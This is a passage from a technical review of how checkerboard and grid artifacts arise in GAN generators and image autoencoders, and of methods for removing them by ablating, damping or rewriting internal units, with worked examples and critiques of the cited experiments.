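| Zero insertion | 84.8%, 88.2%, 99.8% | 69.1, 60.3, 47.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.1% | 87.5, 70.7, 48.7 |
| Bilinear | 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% | 84.7, 78.7, 52.2 |

Interpolation nearly eliminated detection, but zero insertion, which kept the spectral defect, had the best FID in all three GANs. FID evidently doesn't track this defect, so a researcher choosing among these networks by FID alone would pick the ones that still had it.

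One exception is StarGAN, which alters attributes such as hair colour in a photograph. Bilinear interpolation removed its discrepancy, but nearest-neighbour interpolation did not. Chandrasegaran and colleagues also found that the code behind the spectral penalty already used nearest-neighbour interpolation and three 5×5 convolutions. They report that this design is sufficient without the penalty, although they list it as an exception for one of their three GANs. Either way, the success of Durall and colleagues is weak evidence that the penalty itself works.

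High-frequency excess also differs from a visible checkerboard. With a 3×3 kernel of equal weights at stride 2, most of the uneven-overlap pattern consists of horizontal and vertical stripes. On a frequency scale where 1 is alternation in both directions at once, about 95% of the pattern's power lies at 0.71, just below the 0.75–1 range that Chandrasegaran and colleagues concentrated on. Their experiments link zero insertion to an excess in that range, but only indirectly to what a viewer would notice.

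Conversely, artifacts can remain in an image's spectrum after the visible pattern is gone. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) observes that replacing transposed convolution with interpolation had dealt with the visible grids, but that images from newer GANs could still be identified by their spectra. The team trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, using nearest-neighbour upsampling, bilinear upsampling and a wider smoothing filter. The artifacts in the average spectrum of 10,000 pictures became less severe as the filter widened.

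### Whether the rest of the network can compensate

*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tested the generator and the discriminator separately to find out why, if zero insertion causes the excess, the convolutions that follow don't learn to remove it.

To study the generator, the researchers removed the discriminator and trained a network to reproduce ten given images by minimising squared error. Zero insertion and sub-pixel convolution both left a peak at the highest frequency, but adding a penalty on the logarithm of the spectrum removed it. The filters could therefore cancel the pattern, but training on squared error alone did little to make them do so, because the pattern adds so little to that error. The two operations prone to checkerboards also reproduced faces most accurately, at 42.4 and 42.3 dB without the penalty, against 40.9 dB for nearest-neighbour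 and 34.9 dB for bilinear interpolation. This fits the earlier observation that ruling out the pattern restricts what a layer can produce.

Whether a network can compensate probably depends on how much of it comes after the upsampling. This may explain why the finding seems to contradict the failure of 3×3 filters in Durall's autoencoder, which had at most three convolutions after a single upsampling step, whereas this was a full generator working on ten small images.

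To test the discriminator, Schwarz and her co-authors replaced the generator with ten freely adjustable images and updated them using the discriminator's gradient. Every discriminator that reduced resolution left artifacts. On faces, strided convolution reached a PSNR of 25.5 dB, average pooling 25.4 dB and pooling after a blur 24.2 dB, while a fully connected network with no downsampling reached 28.1 dB. Strided convolution, the source of the artifacts in the 2016 experiment, was thus no worse than the other downsampling methods on this measure, though PSNR reflects all errors, not only checkerboards.

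They also tried to repair finished networks. StyleGAN2, the redesigned StyleGAN, uses bilinear upsampling and still has a peak at the highest frequency. The researchers continued training it with an extra discriminator that receives only the spectrum, until the discriminator had processed 2.5 million images. They then measured how accurately a classifier could tell real from generated pictures by their spectra, where 50% would be ideal. Accuracy fell from 92% to 80% for cats, from 92% to 66% for dogs and from 99% to 94% for human faces, where the peak remained. FID got worse in all three cases, rising from 6.5 to 8.4 for cats, from 7.4 to 12.1 for dogs and from 2.8 to 3.1 for faces.

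### Grids in image autoencoders

In a latent diffusion model, the decoder comes from an *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress an image and rebuild it. Developers often add a discriminator to this training because reconstructions are otherwise blurry. In *VIVAT*, Novitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) describe five defects they encountered while training such an autoencoder. One was a grid, which appeared when the discriminator's part of the training objective had too much weight. They lowered that weight to remove the grid, and in the final version it was 0.01, compared with 1 for squared error. They don't give the grid's period, so it's unclear whether it is a checkerboard in the strict sense.

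Lowering the weight can make images blurrier, because a stronger discriminator also reduces blur. The researchers dealt with blur mainly by reducing another term tenfold, the one that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution.

A second defect was a frame of blur around the picture. Convolutions need values beyond the picture's edge, and *zero padding*, the usual choice, sets these to zero. The team switched to *reflect padding*, which mirrors the nearby values, and reports that this removed the blur completely. They also say that many open-source networks use zero padding without getting the blur, so zero padding alone can't be causing it.

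The evidence that these remedies work is again a set of before-and-after pictures. The measurements in *VIVAT* compare its final autoencoder with other developers' models. On 256×256 photographs, the VIVAT autoencoder reached 31.25 dB and the autoencoder of the image model Flux reached 31.09 dB. At 512×512, Flux was slightly ahead, with 33.99 dB against 33.82 dB. On faces at 1024×1024, the VIVAT autoencoder reached 39.35 dB and the best competitor 39.12 dB. These models also differ in data and design, and the final VIVAT autoencoder includes every remedy, so the figures don't show how much any single change contributed.

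Some developers now train autoencoders without a discriminator. The *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) finds that a discriminator is unnecessary for sharp reconstructions when the training budget is large enough. It cites stability and efficiency, rather than grid artifacts, as the reasons for leaving it out.

An autoencoder can be tested without new training by passing real photographs through its encoder and decoder, with no diffusion in between. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4. The errors resembled those in pictures that the full system had partly repainted, with a correlation of 0.6 between the two. The defect was a loss of fine detail, but the same test would work for a grid. If a grid appears in a reconstructed photograph, the diffusion part isn't needed to produce it. The decoder could still be the cause if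 no grid appears, since generated latents may differ from encoded ones.

### From a cause to an edit

Every repair in these comparisons involved training, either from the start or, for StyleGAN2, on top of a finished network. The comparisons show that an operation or a training choice affects the pattern, but not that editing a finished generator would remove the pattern and preserve the picture. How far their findings apply to such edits depends on what causes the pattern.

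Zero insertion in a trained stride-2 layer can be replaced with nearest-neighbour copying, with the layer's weights divided by four to keep the brightness. This edit has the same effect, including the blur, as the box filter that Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya added to trained super-resolution networks. The good pictures in the GAN comparisons, however, came from networks that were trained with interpolation.

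Padding has no weights, so anyone could switch a trained decoder from zero padding to reflection padding. But the decoder's filters were trained to work with zeros at the edges, and Novitskiy and colleagues tested reflection padding only in a network trained with it.

If the discriminator caused the artifacts, the trained generator has no comparable component to edit. The generator runs without the discriminator, and lowering the discriminator's weight in the training objective has no effect once training is over. Any pattern the generator learned from the discriminator is now in the generator's weights, possibly far from any upsampling layer, so removing it without retraining requires finding the units that produce it.

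## Switching off units that people or FID scores flag as defective

Bau and colleagues introduced the practice of finding defective units and switching them off in *GAN Dissection* (2018). They flagged 20 units by looking at pictures, set the units' activations to zero, and found that most viewers preferred the result. They tested the edit on visual defects in general and did not mention checkerboards, grids or any other regular pattern.

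### Choosing the units by eye

The generator was a Progressive GAN, which is trained on small images first and then on larger ones. Its layer 4 has 512 units. Bau and colleagues generated 1,000 images and, for each unit, looked at the ten in which that unit was most active. They flagged the unit if those images had noticeable defects. They report that finding 20 such units typically takes ten minutes, or just over a second for each of the 512 units.

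The edit itself is the ablation described earlier, which can apply to the whole feature map or only to some positions in it. If x_a is the image with the units U set to zero and x_i the image with them set to the constant k, their average causal effect on a class c, such as trees, is

δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)].

Here s_c(x) marks where a segmentation network recognises c in the image, and E is the average over random inputs and positions.

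For objects, the researchers searched for the units with the largest causal effect. There are roughly 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, too many to try, so they gave each unit a number α between 0 and 1. A unit's activation r becomes (1 − α)r in the partly ablated image and αk + (1 − α)r in the partly inserted one. They adjusted all the α values together by gradient descent to maximise δ, with a penalty that kept the values small, and took the 20 units with the highest α.

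They could not have used this search for defects, because it needs a network that recognises the thing to be removed, and theirs recognised only 336 classes of object, 29 parts and 25 materials. It had no label even for the white bars that one unit in a living-room generator consistently drew across the top and bottom of the picture. It also mislabelled badly distorted images, detecting sky, ground and buildings in bedrooms generated by an older GAN.

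The 20 artifact units were each chosen on a correlation: pictures look bad when the unit is active. Ablating all 20 together shows that the group causes defects, but some of the units may contribute nothing.

Ten images are also a small sample for judging a unit. In the living-room generator, people who saw the 20 images that most activated unit 118 called it a sofa unit, but the segmentation network's labels for 1,000 images showed that it responded mostly to ceilings. Similarly, a unit could look defective in its top ten images but improve the others.

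### What the ablation changed

In *On the Units of GANs*, the record of an invited talk about their 2018 work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues describe the same procedure but give different numbers. Neither text explains the difference.

| Units set to zero | FID, *GAN Dissection* | Preferred to original | FID, talk record | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | | 52.87 | |
| 20 flagged units | 27.14 | 72.4% | 32.11 | 79.0% |
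| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% | 52.27 | 50.8% |

FID falls by 37% in one version and 39% in the other, and ablating random units makes almost no difference in either.

However, Bau and colleagues computed the FID figures by comparing 50,000 real photographs with 10,000 generated images chosen because the flagged units were highly active in them. Defects should be most common in these images, so the edit should help most there. A random sample of the generator's images might improve much less. Bau and colleagues write that this simple change "beats state-of-the-art GANs models", but the comparison only shows that the edited network beats the unedited one on the selected images.

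The random-unit control rules out the possibility that switching off any 20 units would help, but it is weaker than it looks. The flagged units are highly active in the test images because of how they were chosen, whereas the random units may be nearly inactive, in which case setting them to zero changes very little. A stricter control would ablate 20 unflagged units that are just as active in the same images.

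Bau and colleagues also say that pixels without artifacts stay the same, but they support this with example pictures rather than a measurement. Still, the preference score suggests that any damage was usually less noticeable than the improvement.

Experiments on removing objects suggest which defects this method can remove. In a generator of conference rooms, switching off 20 units per object class erased most people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller or sparser but rarely disappeared. In other kinds of scene, the generator sometimes replaced windows with similar-looking objects such as paintings. The researchers suspect that an object is harder to remove if the generator has learned to always include it, as it does with chairs in conference rooms. If they are right, an occasional defect should be easier to remove than one that appears in every picture, as a checkerboard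 often does.

### Letting FID choose the units

Flagging units by eye is quick, but someone has to do it again for every model, so Bau and colleagues tried scoring units automatically. They generated 200,000 images. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images that activated it most and computed the FID between those and 50,000 real photographs.

Most units scored well, but a few scored much worse. The 20 worst included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. Two random sets of 20 out of 512 would share fewer than one unit on average, so the score partly agrees with human judgement. It also helped with labelling. When the researchers ignored units with an FID of 55 or more in the older bedroom GAN, the spurious sky and building labels disappeared.

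Ablating the automatically chosen units worked nearly as well as ablating the hand-picked ones:

| Units set to zero | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 43.16 |
| 20 flagged by people | 27.14 |
| 20 with the highest per-unit FID | 27.6 |
| Both lists together (30 units) | 26.1 |
| 20 random units | 43.17 |

The two lists do equally well although they share only half their units. Adding the ten units that only FID flagged to the list people made gains only about 1.0 points, and adding the ten that only people flagged to the FID list gains about 1.5. If the units' effects added up, the ten shared units would account for about 14.5 of the combined list's 17 points. But the effects may not add up, since two units can contribute to the same artifact and switching off either might be enough to remove it. The paper does not report ablating the ten shared units alone, which would have settled this.

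The automatic version is also circular in a way the manual one is not, because it uses FID both to select the units and to evaluate the result. The paper gives no human preference score for the automatic version.

FID scores can also be misleading because each unit's 10,000 images are a skewed sample, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that responds to an uncommon style of bedroom could get a high FID even if the generator drew that style perfectly, since a set of such bedrooms differs from the full range of photographs. *GAN Dissection* treats this as tolerable in practice, but *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) describes a unit in a church generator whose images look natural even though its FID is the fifth highest of 512.

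### Whether this would find a checkerboard

The defects in these experiments are only loosely described. *Visualizing and Understanding Generative Adversarial Networks* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a short abstract of the same work, labels its examples as bedroom images with artifacts. On their project page, Bau and colleagues describe "terribly unrealistic images" caused by specific sets of neurons, which sounds more like large, obvious failures than a fine texture.

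Layer 4 is also too coarse to produce a two-pixel checkerboard directly. A Progressive GAN for 256×256 images has two convolutional layers at each resolution, starting from 4×4, so layer 4 produces an 8×8 grid. Each position in that grid corresponds to a 32×32 block of pixels in the image. If a unit alternated between high and low from one position to the next, its pattern would repeat every 64 pixels. Later layers would have to produce the two-pixel checkerboard in response to the unit.

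Switching off early units might still reduce checkerboards, because an early unit can have a large effect on fine detail. When Bau and colleagues switched on door units at single positions in layer 4, the resulting changes grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. But a Progressive GAN lacks the most common source of checkerboards, because it raises resolution by copying each value into a 2×2 block before it convolves, which is a form of resize-convolution.

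In a generator that does produce checkerboard artifacts, both ways of choosing units would probably fail. If the pattern is in every picture, it is in the top ten pictures for every unit, and a person looking through them has no reason to flag one unit over another. The pattern would also raise the FID scores of all the units together, leaving their ranking much the same. FID may not respond much to the pattern anyway, since in the comparisons of upsampling layers, the networks that kept their high-frequency defect had the best FID.

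The causal-effect formula is more promising, because s_c could measure the strength of the checkerboard pattern instead of mapping trees. For example, it could measure the power at a period of two pixels in smooth areas. One could then use the same search to look for late-layer units that raise s_c. Bau and colleagues did not try this.

### Rewriting a layer's weights

Setting a unit to zero also removes whatever it contributes to the rest of the picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu et al., 2020) proposes a narrower edit that changes how a layer responds to one kind of input while disturbing its other responses as little as possible.

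One approach treats a convolutional layer as a memory. The activations of all input channels at one position form a list of numbers k, called the *key*. The layer multiplies the key by its weight matrix W to get the *value*, v = Wk, which is the small patch of output that this position contributes. With 512 input channels, 256 output channels and a 3×3 kernel, a key has 512 numbers and a value has 256 × 3 × 3 = 2,304.

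Suppose the key k* occurs where the generator draws a watermark, and v* is the value the layer should produce there instead. The new weights W₁ have to satisfy W₁k* = v* exactly, and otherwise keep the squared error over all the stored associations as small as possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k*.

C is the matrix KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys the layer normally receives, so it records which channels tend to be active together. The vector Λ follows from the condition on k*:

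Λ = (v* − W₀k*) / (dᵀk*).

Adding Λdᵀ to W is a *rank-one* change, because every row of Λdᵀ is a multiple of d. It changes the output for any other key k by Λ(dᵀk), so the output stays the same when dᵀk is zero.

A small invented example shows how this differs from ablation. A layer has two input channels, A and B, and a single output with weights (3, 1). A brick wall produces the key (1, 1) at 100 positions, and a watermark produces (1, 0) at one position, so C has rows (101, 100) and (100, 100), and d is (1, −1). The output at the watermark should be 0 instead of 3, so Λ is −3 and the new weights are (0, 4).

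| Edit | Weights | Output at the wall | Output at the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| A ablated | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Rank-one update | (0, 4) | 4 | 0 |

Both edits stop the layer from using A, but the rank-one update also makes B supply what A contributed to the wall. A real layer has far more kinds of key than channels, so no d leaves all of them unaffected. The factor C⁻¹ directs the change away from the most common combinations of activity.

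The formula for Λ does not hold for real layers, which also contain nonlinear steps. Bau and colleagues still compute d as above but find Λ by numerical optimisation on the example. The edit is then not strictly closed-form, but it still counts as editing without retraining because it changes one layer in one direction and needs no new training images. They report that an edit takes about eight seconds on a single GPU.

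### Removing watermarks both ways

Bau and colleagues compared the two edits on a StyleGAN2 generator of churches. Some of its images have text in the middle or along the bottom that resembles the stock-photo watermarks in its training data. They marked the text in ten generated images and scored each unit by its squared activation in the marked areas, relative to its variance. They then set the 30 or 60 highest-scoring units to zero and counted the visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

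| Edit | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one update | 0 | 0 |

Switching off 60 units instead of 30 removed only two more watermarks and began to alter the churches. The rank-one update removed all the watermarks, and the researchers say it made few changes to the main content.

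The update still relied partly on ablation. Its direction came from the ten marked images, but its target v* came from a single image in which switching off 30 units had removed the watermark. The update generalised better than that ablation, which suggests that the 30 units roughly approximated a single direction in the layer.

Bau and colleagues report no numbers for damage to the rest of the picture in this test. They do for another edit to the same generator, a rank-ten update that turned domes into spires. They measured the change outside the domes with *LPIPS*, a distance between two pictures based on the internal features of an image classifier. The change was 0.02 with their method, 0.29 when they optimised the same layer without restricting the direction, and 0.36 when they fine-tuned all the weights. Restricting the direction evidently helps a lot to keep the edit narrow. Even so,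 viewers found the unmodified picture more realistic than the edited one in 63.8% of comparisons.

FID would have been a poor guide to the watermark edit, because the real photographs also contain watermarks. Removing them from the generated images makes those images less like the training data, which could worsen the score. The generator accurately learned watermarks from flawed training examples, whereas a checkerboard usually comes from the network's design.

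In theory, the rank-one form suits checkerboards. In the earlier two-channel example, correcting channel A's kernel from (1, 1, 1) to (0.75, 1.5, 0.75) is a rank-one update in which d selects channel A and Λ is (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25). This d comes from the phase sums. A d computed from one typical key, as in the watermark edit, would flatten the output for that key but could leave a checkerboard wherever the channels are active in different proportions.

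## Choosing units with a trained defect classifier

Choosing units by eye or by FID ignores where in the image the defect is. If stains tend to appear in rooms with sofas, a unit that generates sofas can be mistaken for the cause. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues also use the defect's location. They train a classifier to recognise defective images, map the region its classification depends on, and look for generator units that are active there. They then damp those units in several layers. The method targets visual defects in general, and they list a checkerboard pattern among these but give no separate result for it.

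### From labelled images to a mask

Tousi and colleagues used three Progressive GANs that generate churches, bedrooms and celebrity faces. They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or defective, and found defects in 16.8% of the churches, 38.7% of the faces and 40.9% of the bedrooms. For their tests they collected 1,000 defective images from each generator. At the defect rate for churches, that requires looking through about 6,000 images.

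Choi, Chang and Choi (2022) count the handmade labels as a drawback in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* The GAN's own discriminator needs no such labels, but its scores for normal and defective faces overlapped, and it gave different scores to two faces with similar background defects.

The classifier is built on ResNet-18, an existing image classifier. ResNet-18 turns an image into a stack of feature maps and averages each map to a single number. One new layer converts these averages into scores for three classes: defective, normal and real photograph. Training changes only this layer, while the weights of ResNet-18 and the generator stay fixed.

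The classifier gives a verdict on the whole image, so the researchers need another step to locate the defect. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe how to compute a map of the regions that support a convolutional classifier's output. Let Aᵏ be the k-th feature map of the last convolutional layer and y the score for "defective". The importance of map k is the average effect of its activations on the score,

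αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ,

where Z is the number of positions in the map. The mask is then

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

In this classifier a single layer follows the averaging, so each αₖ is the layer's weight for map k, apart from a constant factor. Suppose two maps have weights 2 and −1. Where their activations are 3 and 1, the weighted sum is 5, and so is the mask's value. Where they are 1 and 4, the weighted sum is −2, which ReLU turns into zero.

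The mask is coarse because it is the size of the last feature map. ResNet-18 shrinks each side by a factor of 32, so a 224×224-pixel input gives a mask of only 7×7 cells. The mask can also mark the wrong place. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects in photographs, the top prediction was wrong for 56.5% of the images, although the classifier mislabeled the object in only 30.4%. In about a quarter of the images, then, the label was right but the box was wrong. A defect with no clear outline is probably harder to locate than an object.

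### The defective score

Each unit gets a threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counted over all images. The area above the threshold is the unit's active area, which the researchers enlarge to the size of the mask. The *defective score* of unit u is its average overlap with the mask:

DS(u) = (1/|X|) Σₓ |A_u(x) ∩ L(x)| / |A_u(x) ∪ L(x)|.

Here X is the set of defective images, A_u(x) is the unit's active area in image x, and L(x) is the mask. For example, suppose a unit is active over 30 pixels, the mask covers 20, and they share 10. Together they cover 30 + 20 − 10 = 40 pixels, so the overlap is 10/40 = 0.25.

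Bau and colleagues used a similar measure to match units with trees, but they divided the total overlap across all images by the total union. Averaging the ratio image by image instead gives a small stain as much weight as a large one.

Like any overlap score, the defective score measures how closely a unit's activity correlates with defects, not whether the unit causes them. Normal images affect the score only through the threshold, so a unit that helps draw every sky can score highly if many defects happen to be in the sky.

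### Why one layer is not enough

The researchers first set the 20 highest-scoring units in layer 6 to zero. In their examples, this barely changed normal images and removed a shadow from a church more successfully than ablating the 20 units with the worst per-unit FID. Neither edit repaired a hole in a church wall or a faulty texture.

To find out why, the researchers looked at what individual units produce. For each unit, they took the 20 images out of 20,000 that activated it most, averaged their feature maps in layer 6, and ran the average through the rest of the generator. Some units gave a clear picture, while others gave a blur because their top images had little in common. Several units produced the same texture error, but the top 20 units had included only some of them. When they picked 15 texture units by hand and switched them all off, the error disappeared.

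Switching off more units from the list can remove more of a defect, but it also damages the rest of the image. In one church image, a stain in the top right corner shrank as the researchers switched off more units, while the trees and the building deteriorated. FID also rose steeply with the number of ablated units in all three generators. This is probably because many units contribute to both defects and ordinary content, so switching off more of them removes more of both.

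### Damping six layers in turn

*Sequential correction* spreads a gentler edit over several layers. Starting at layer 1, it takes the 20% of units with the highest defective scores and multiplies their activations h by a factor below 1:

h′ = λ(1 − DS) · h, with λ = 0.9.

The altered activations go into layer 2, where the procedure damps that layer's highest-scoring units. It repeats this step for each layer through layer 6, then runs the remaining layers as usual.

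A unit with a normalised score of 0.25 keeps 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 of its activation. A unit with a score of 0 keeps 0.9, and one with a score of 1 keeps nothing. The paper doesn't give the formula it uses to normalise scores to between 0 and 1. If the formula divides each score by the largest in its layer, the top-scoring unit in each layer is switched off.

With 512 units per layer, the edit damps about 102 in each layer and about 600 altogether. The damping can compound because each layer receives the output of earlier damped layers. A signal that passed only through units with a factor of 0.675, and was otherwise unchanged, would fall to about 9% of its original strength after six layers.

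The multipliers are the same for every image, so one could build them into the weights of the next layers, as with ablation, and run the edited generator without the classifier.

The researchers chose the settings using images of faces. Damping 20% of the units gave the best FID, and stopping at layer 6 gave the best *realism score*, which compares the features of a single image with those of real photographs. FID differed little between stopping points in the early layers but rose sharply when the edit continued to layer 9 or 12. Editing that far probably removes local detail that good images need.

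A local version replaces the factor λ(1 − DS) with 1 − L(x), where L(x) is the mask of the individual image, reduced to the size of the layer. This sets the selected units to zero where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. In one example, this limited the change to the area around the defect, but some change can still spread beyond the mask because later convolutions mix neighbouring positions. The local version also needs a new mask for each image, which requires generating the image, running the classifier and generating the image again. It can't be made a permanent change to the weights.

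### How far the edits closed the gap in FID

For the main comparison, Tousi and colleagues corrected the 1,000 defective images from each generator and compared each set with 1,000 real photographs. The small samples inflate FID, so these scores aren't comparable with those of Bau and colleagues.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, no edit | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
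| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst per-unit FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective scores ablated, one layer | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal, no edit | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

The normal images show how well the generator performs without defects. For churches, the gap between defective and normal images is 46.95 − 22.37 = 24.58 points, and sequential correction closes 22.99 points of that gap, or 94%. It closes 64% of the gap for bedrooms and 23% for faces. Ablation in one layer closes 57% for churches, 51% for bedrooms and 12% for faces.

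Choosing units by per-unit FID improved results for churches and bedrooms but made faces worse, with a score of 44.37 compared with 36.16 without any edit. Ablating random units harmed faces less. This fits the earlier objection that a high per-unit FID can just mean that a unit produces something uncommon.

Random ablation raised FID by about six points in each generator, whereas in *GAN Dissection* it made almost no difference. This is probably because more units were ablated here, since Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units and the general setting here is 20% of a layer. Choosing units by their defective score evidently works better than choosing them at random. But sequential correction edits more layers than the single-layer edit and also damps units instead of zeroing them, and the table has no row that separates the two changes.

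The tests may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers computed the defective scores from defective images and do not mention keeping the 1,000 test images separate. They chose the stopping layer using the realism scores of 1,000 defective faces, apparently the same ones as in the final test. Even so, faces improved the least.

### What people thought of the corrected images

People then judged 500 corrected images from each generator. They labelled each one again as normal or defective, and also compared it with the original to decide whether the defect had improved. The results in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* show how often the raters agreed:

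| Judgement of corrected images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, average over raters | 54.5% | 53.0% | 46.8% |
| Normal, all raters agreeing | 40.8% | 43.2% | 33.4% |
| Raters divided | 27.4% | 19.6% | 26.8% |
| Defective, all raters agreeing | 31.8% | 37.2% | 39.8% |
| Improved | 86.1% | 96.0% | 95.5% |

Most images got better, but only about half became acceptable. FID did not match the human ratings. The churches scored almost as well as normal ones on FID, yet all the raters still found a defect in nearly a third of them. People considered 96% of the faces improved, although their FID improved little.

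The figures for normal images have no baseline. All the originals had been labelled defective, but raters disagreed about the corrected version in a fifth to a quarter of cases, so the line between normal and defective is vague. Some of the originals would probably have been rated normal if they had been judged again. Including unedited images in the test would have shown how many.

A permanent edit also changes images that were already fine. Defective images make up 16.8% of the generated churches, and raters accepted 54.5% of the corrected ones, so the edit would repair about 9% of all generated churches. If it spoiled more than 11% of the good ones, the generator would produce more defective churches than before. The researchers show examples in which normal images keep their outline, but they report neither an FID nor human judgements for normal images after the edit.

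### Missing glasses and turned faces

In some faces that Tousi and colleagues show, the defect was in the background, but the edit also removed the person's glasses or sunglasses. They suspect that the classifier had learned undesirable features. If glasses were more common in the defective training images, for instance, the mask could cover them, and units that draw glasses would get high defective scores. The raters could still have marked such a face as improved, because they were judging the original defect.

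In another face, blond hair replaced the stains, but the head also turned to a different angle. In one church, the edit cleared up a muddled pattern on the door but also altered the building's structure. The researchers attribute these side effects to averaging the defective score over many images, which ignores what a unit does in each image. They suggest combining the averaged scores with the masks of individual images.

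### StyleGAN2 and U-Net GAN

The averaged score is hard to apply to StyleGAN2, which adjusts its convolution kernels for each image, so a unit may play different roles in different images. For StyleGAN2 and U-Net GAN, a variant of BigGAN, Tousi and colleagues scored units separately for each image by comparing them with that image's mask.

The edit lowered FID only slightly on 100 defective faces from each generator, from 117.91 to 113.08 for StyleGAN2 (4%) and from 145.15 to 143.85 for U-Net GAN (1%). With so few images, differences of this size are weak evidence of any improvement. Without scores for normal images, it's also impossible to say how much of the gap between defective and normal images the edit closed.

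The mask may be part of the problem, because the researchers trained the face classifier only on Progressive GAN images and did not retrain it for the new generators. Defect detectors often transfer poorly. In *ArtifactLens*, Burgess, Abdal and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors of malformed bodies on five collections of generated images and found that many fine-tuned ones performed worse on collections other than their own.

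### Better detectors

The rest of the procedure doesn't depend on Grad-CAM, so a more precise mask could replace the Grad-CAM one. *Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023) describes a detector trained on images in which people had marked the defective pixels. The detector in *DiffDoctor* (2025) scores each pixel from 0 to 1 by how likely it is to belong to a defect. Such masks can follow the outline of a hand or a stain, while Grad-CAM's 7×7 grid can only show its rough location. *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts* (2025) locates defects while a diffusion model is generating the image, based on the observation that the model's updates to defective regions speed up abruptly and then slow down.

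Detectors can also now be built with fewer labelled images. According to Burgess and colleagues, the strongest earlier detectors needed between 30,000 and 300,000 annotated images. Their system gives an unmodified general vision-language model a few labelled examples along with each new image. With a tenth of the data, it beat the best fine-tuned detector by 8% on F1, a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms. With 200 labelled images, its performance fell by 9%. The system could replace the hand-labelling, but it labels whole images, so something else would still have to supply the mask.

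A detector also finds only the defects its makers define. *DiffDoctor* covers distorted shapes, impossible content such as extra limbs, and watermarks. A regular grid is none of these, so the detector is unlikely to mark one.

### A checkerboard under the defective score

Tousi and colleagues include checkerboard patterns in their definition of a defect. Their criteria for a defective church include a clear, unnatural pattern, such as a checkerboard. Similar criteria cover patterns behind a face and patterns that cross the edge of an object in a bedroom. The raters judged improvement by type of defect, but the published percentages combine all types. They do not report the number of checkerboards before or after the edit, or the period of the patterns. A Progressive GAN enlarges its feature maps by copying values, so these patterns may not be checkerboard artifacts in the strict sense.

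If a checkerboard and the mask both cover every image, every unit gets the same defective score of 0.005, because the threshold makes each unit active in 0.5% of positions on average.

If only some images have the pattern, the score becomes informative again. A unit whose active area in those images is twice its usual size would score 0.01. The ranking would then show which units are more active when the pattern is present, even though the mask gives no information about location.

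Even with a good ranking, the edit would come too early in the network to target a fine pattern. Layer 6 has 16×16 positions, twice as many on each side as the layer Bau and colleagues edited, but it is still too coarse to produce a two-pixel checkerboard directly. That pattern forms in the last layers, which sequential correction does not edit, and extending the edit to layers 9 and 12 made the faces worse.

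## Finding defective units without labelled images

Labelling 2,000 images for each new generator takes time, and the resulting classifier can mistake a pair of glasses for a defect. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, Jeong, Han and Choi (2021) try to find defective units using only the generator. They propose that the neurons that cause a defect are active only for a narrow range of inputs. They tested the method on visual defects in general and give no separate result for checkerboards or other grids.

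### Local activation

A *neuron* here is a single position in a unit's grid, so a unit with an 8×8 grid has 64 neurons. The *latent code* is the list of random numbers, usually 512, that the generator starts from. If one of these numbers changes gradually, the picture does too, and each neuron's activation rises or falls.

Jeong and colleagues compared two units in layer 6 of a Progressive GAN, using a generated face with a defective red background. A neuron in unit 229, which corresponded to the mouth, was highly active over a large area of latent codes. A neuron in unit 179, which corresponded to the red background, was highly active only near that image's code, a pattern they call *local activation*. They picked both units by hand, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

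To measure local activation, they start from the code z₀ and change its d-th number while keeping the others fixed. On each side they look for the nearest point where the neuron's activation g reaches zero, at distance p_r > 0 on the right and p_l < 0 on the left. The slopes from z₀ to these points are

s_r = (g(z₀ + p_r·e_d) − g(z₀)) / p_r and s_l = (g(z₀ + p_l·e_d) − g(z₀)) / p_l,

where e_d is a step of length 1 in the d-th number. The curvature along this number is

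C_d = (s_r − s_l) / (p_r − p_l),

and the *curvature of local activation* is the average of C_d over all the numbers in the code.

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 2 at z₀. The first falls to zero at distance 1 on both sides, so its slope is 2 on the left and −2 on the right, and its curvature is (−2 − 2) / 2 = −2. The second falls to zero at distance 10, so its slopes are 0.2 and −0.2 and its curvature is −0.4 / 20 = −0.02. For a symmetrical peak of height h and half-width p, the curvature is −h/p². Making the peak ten times narrower therefore multiplies the curvature by 100, while doubling its height only doubles the curvature.

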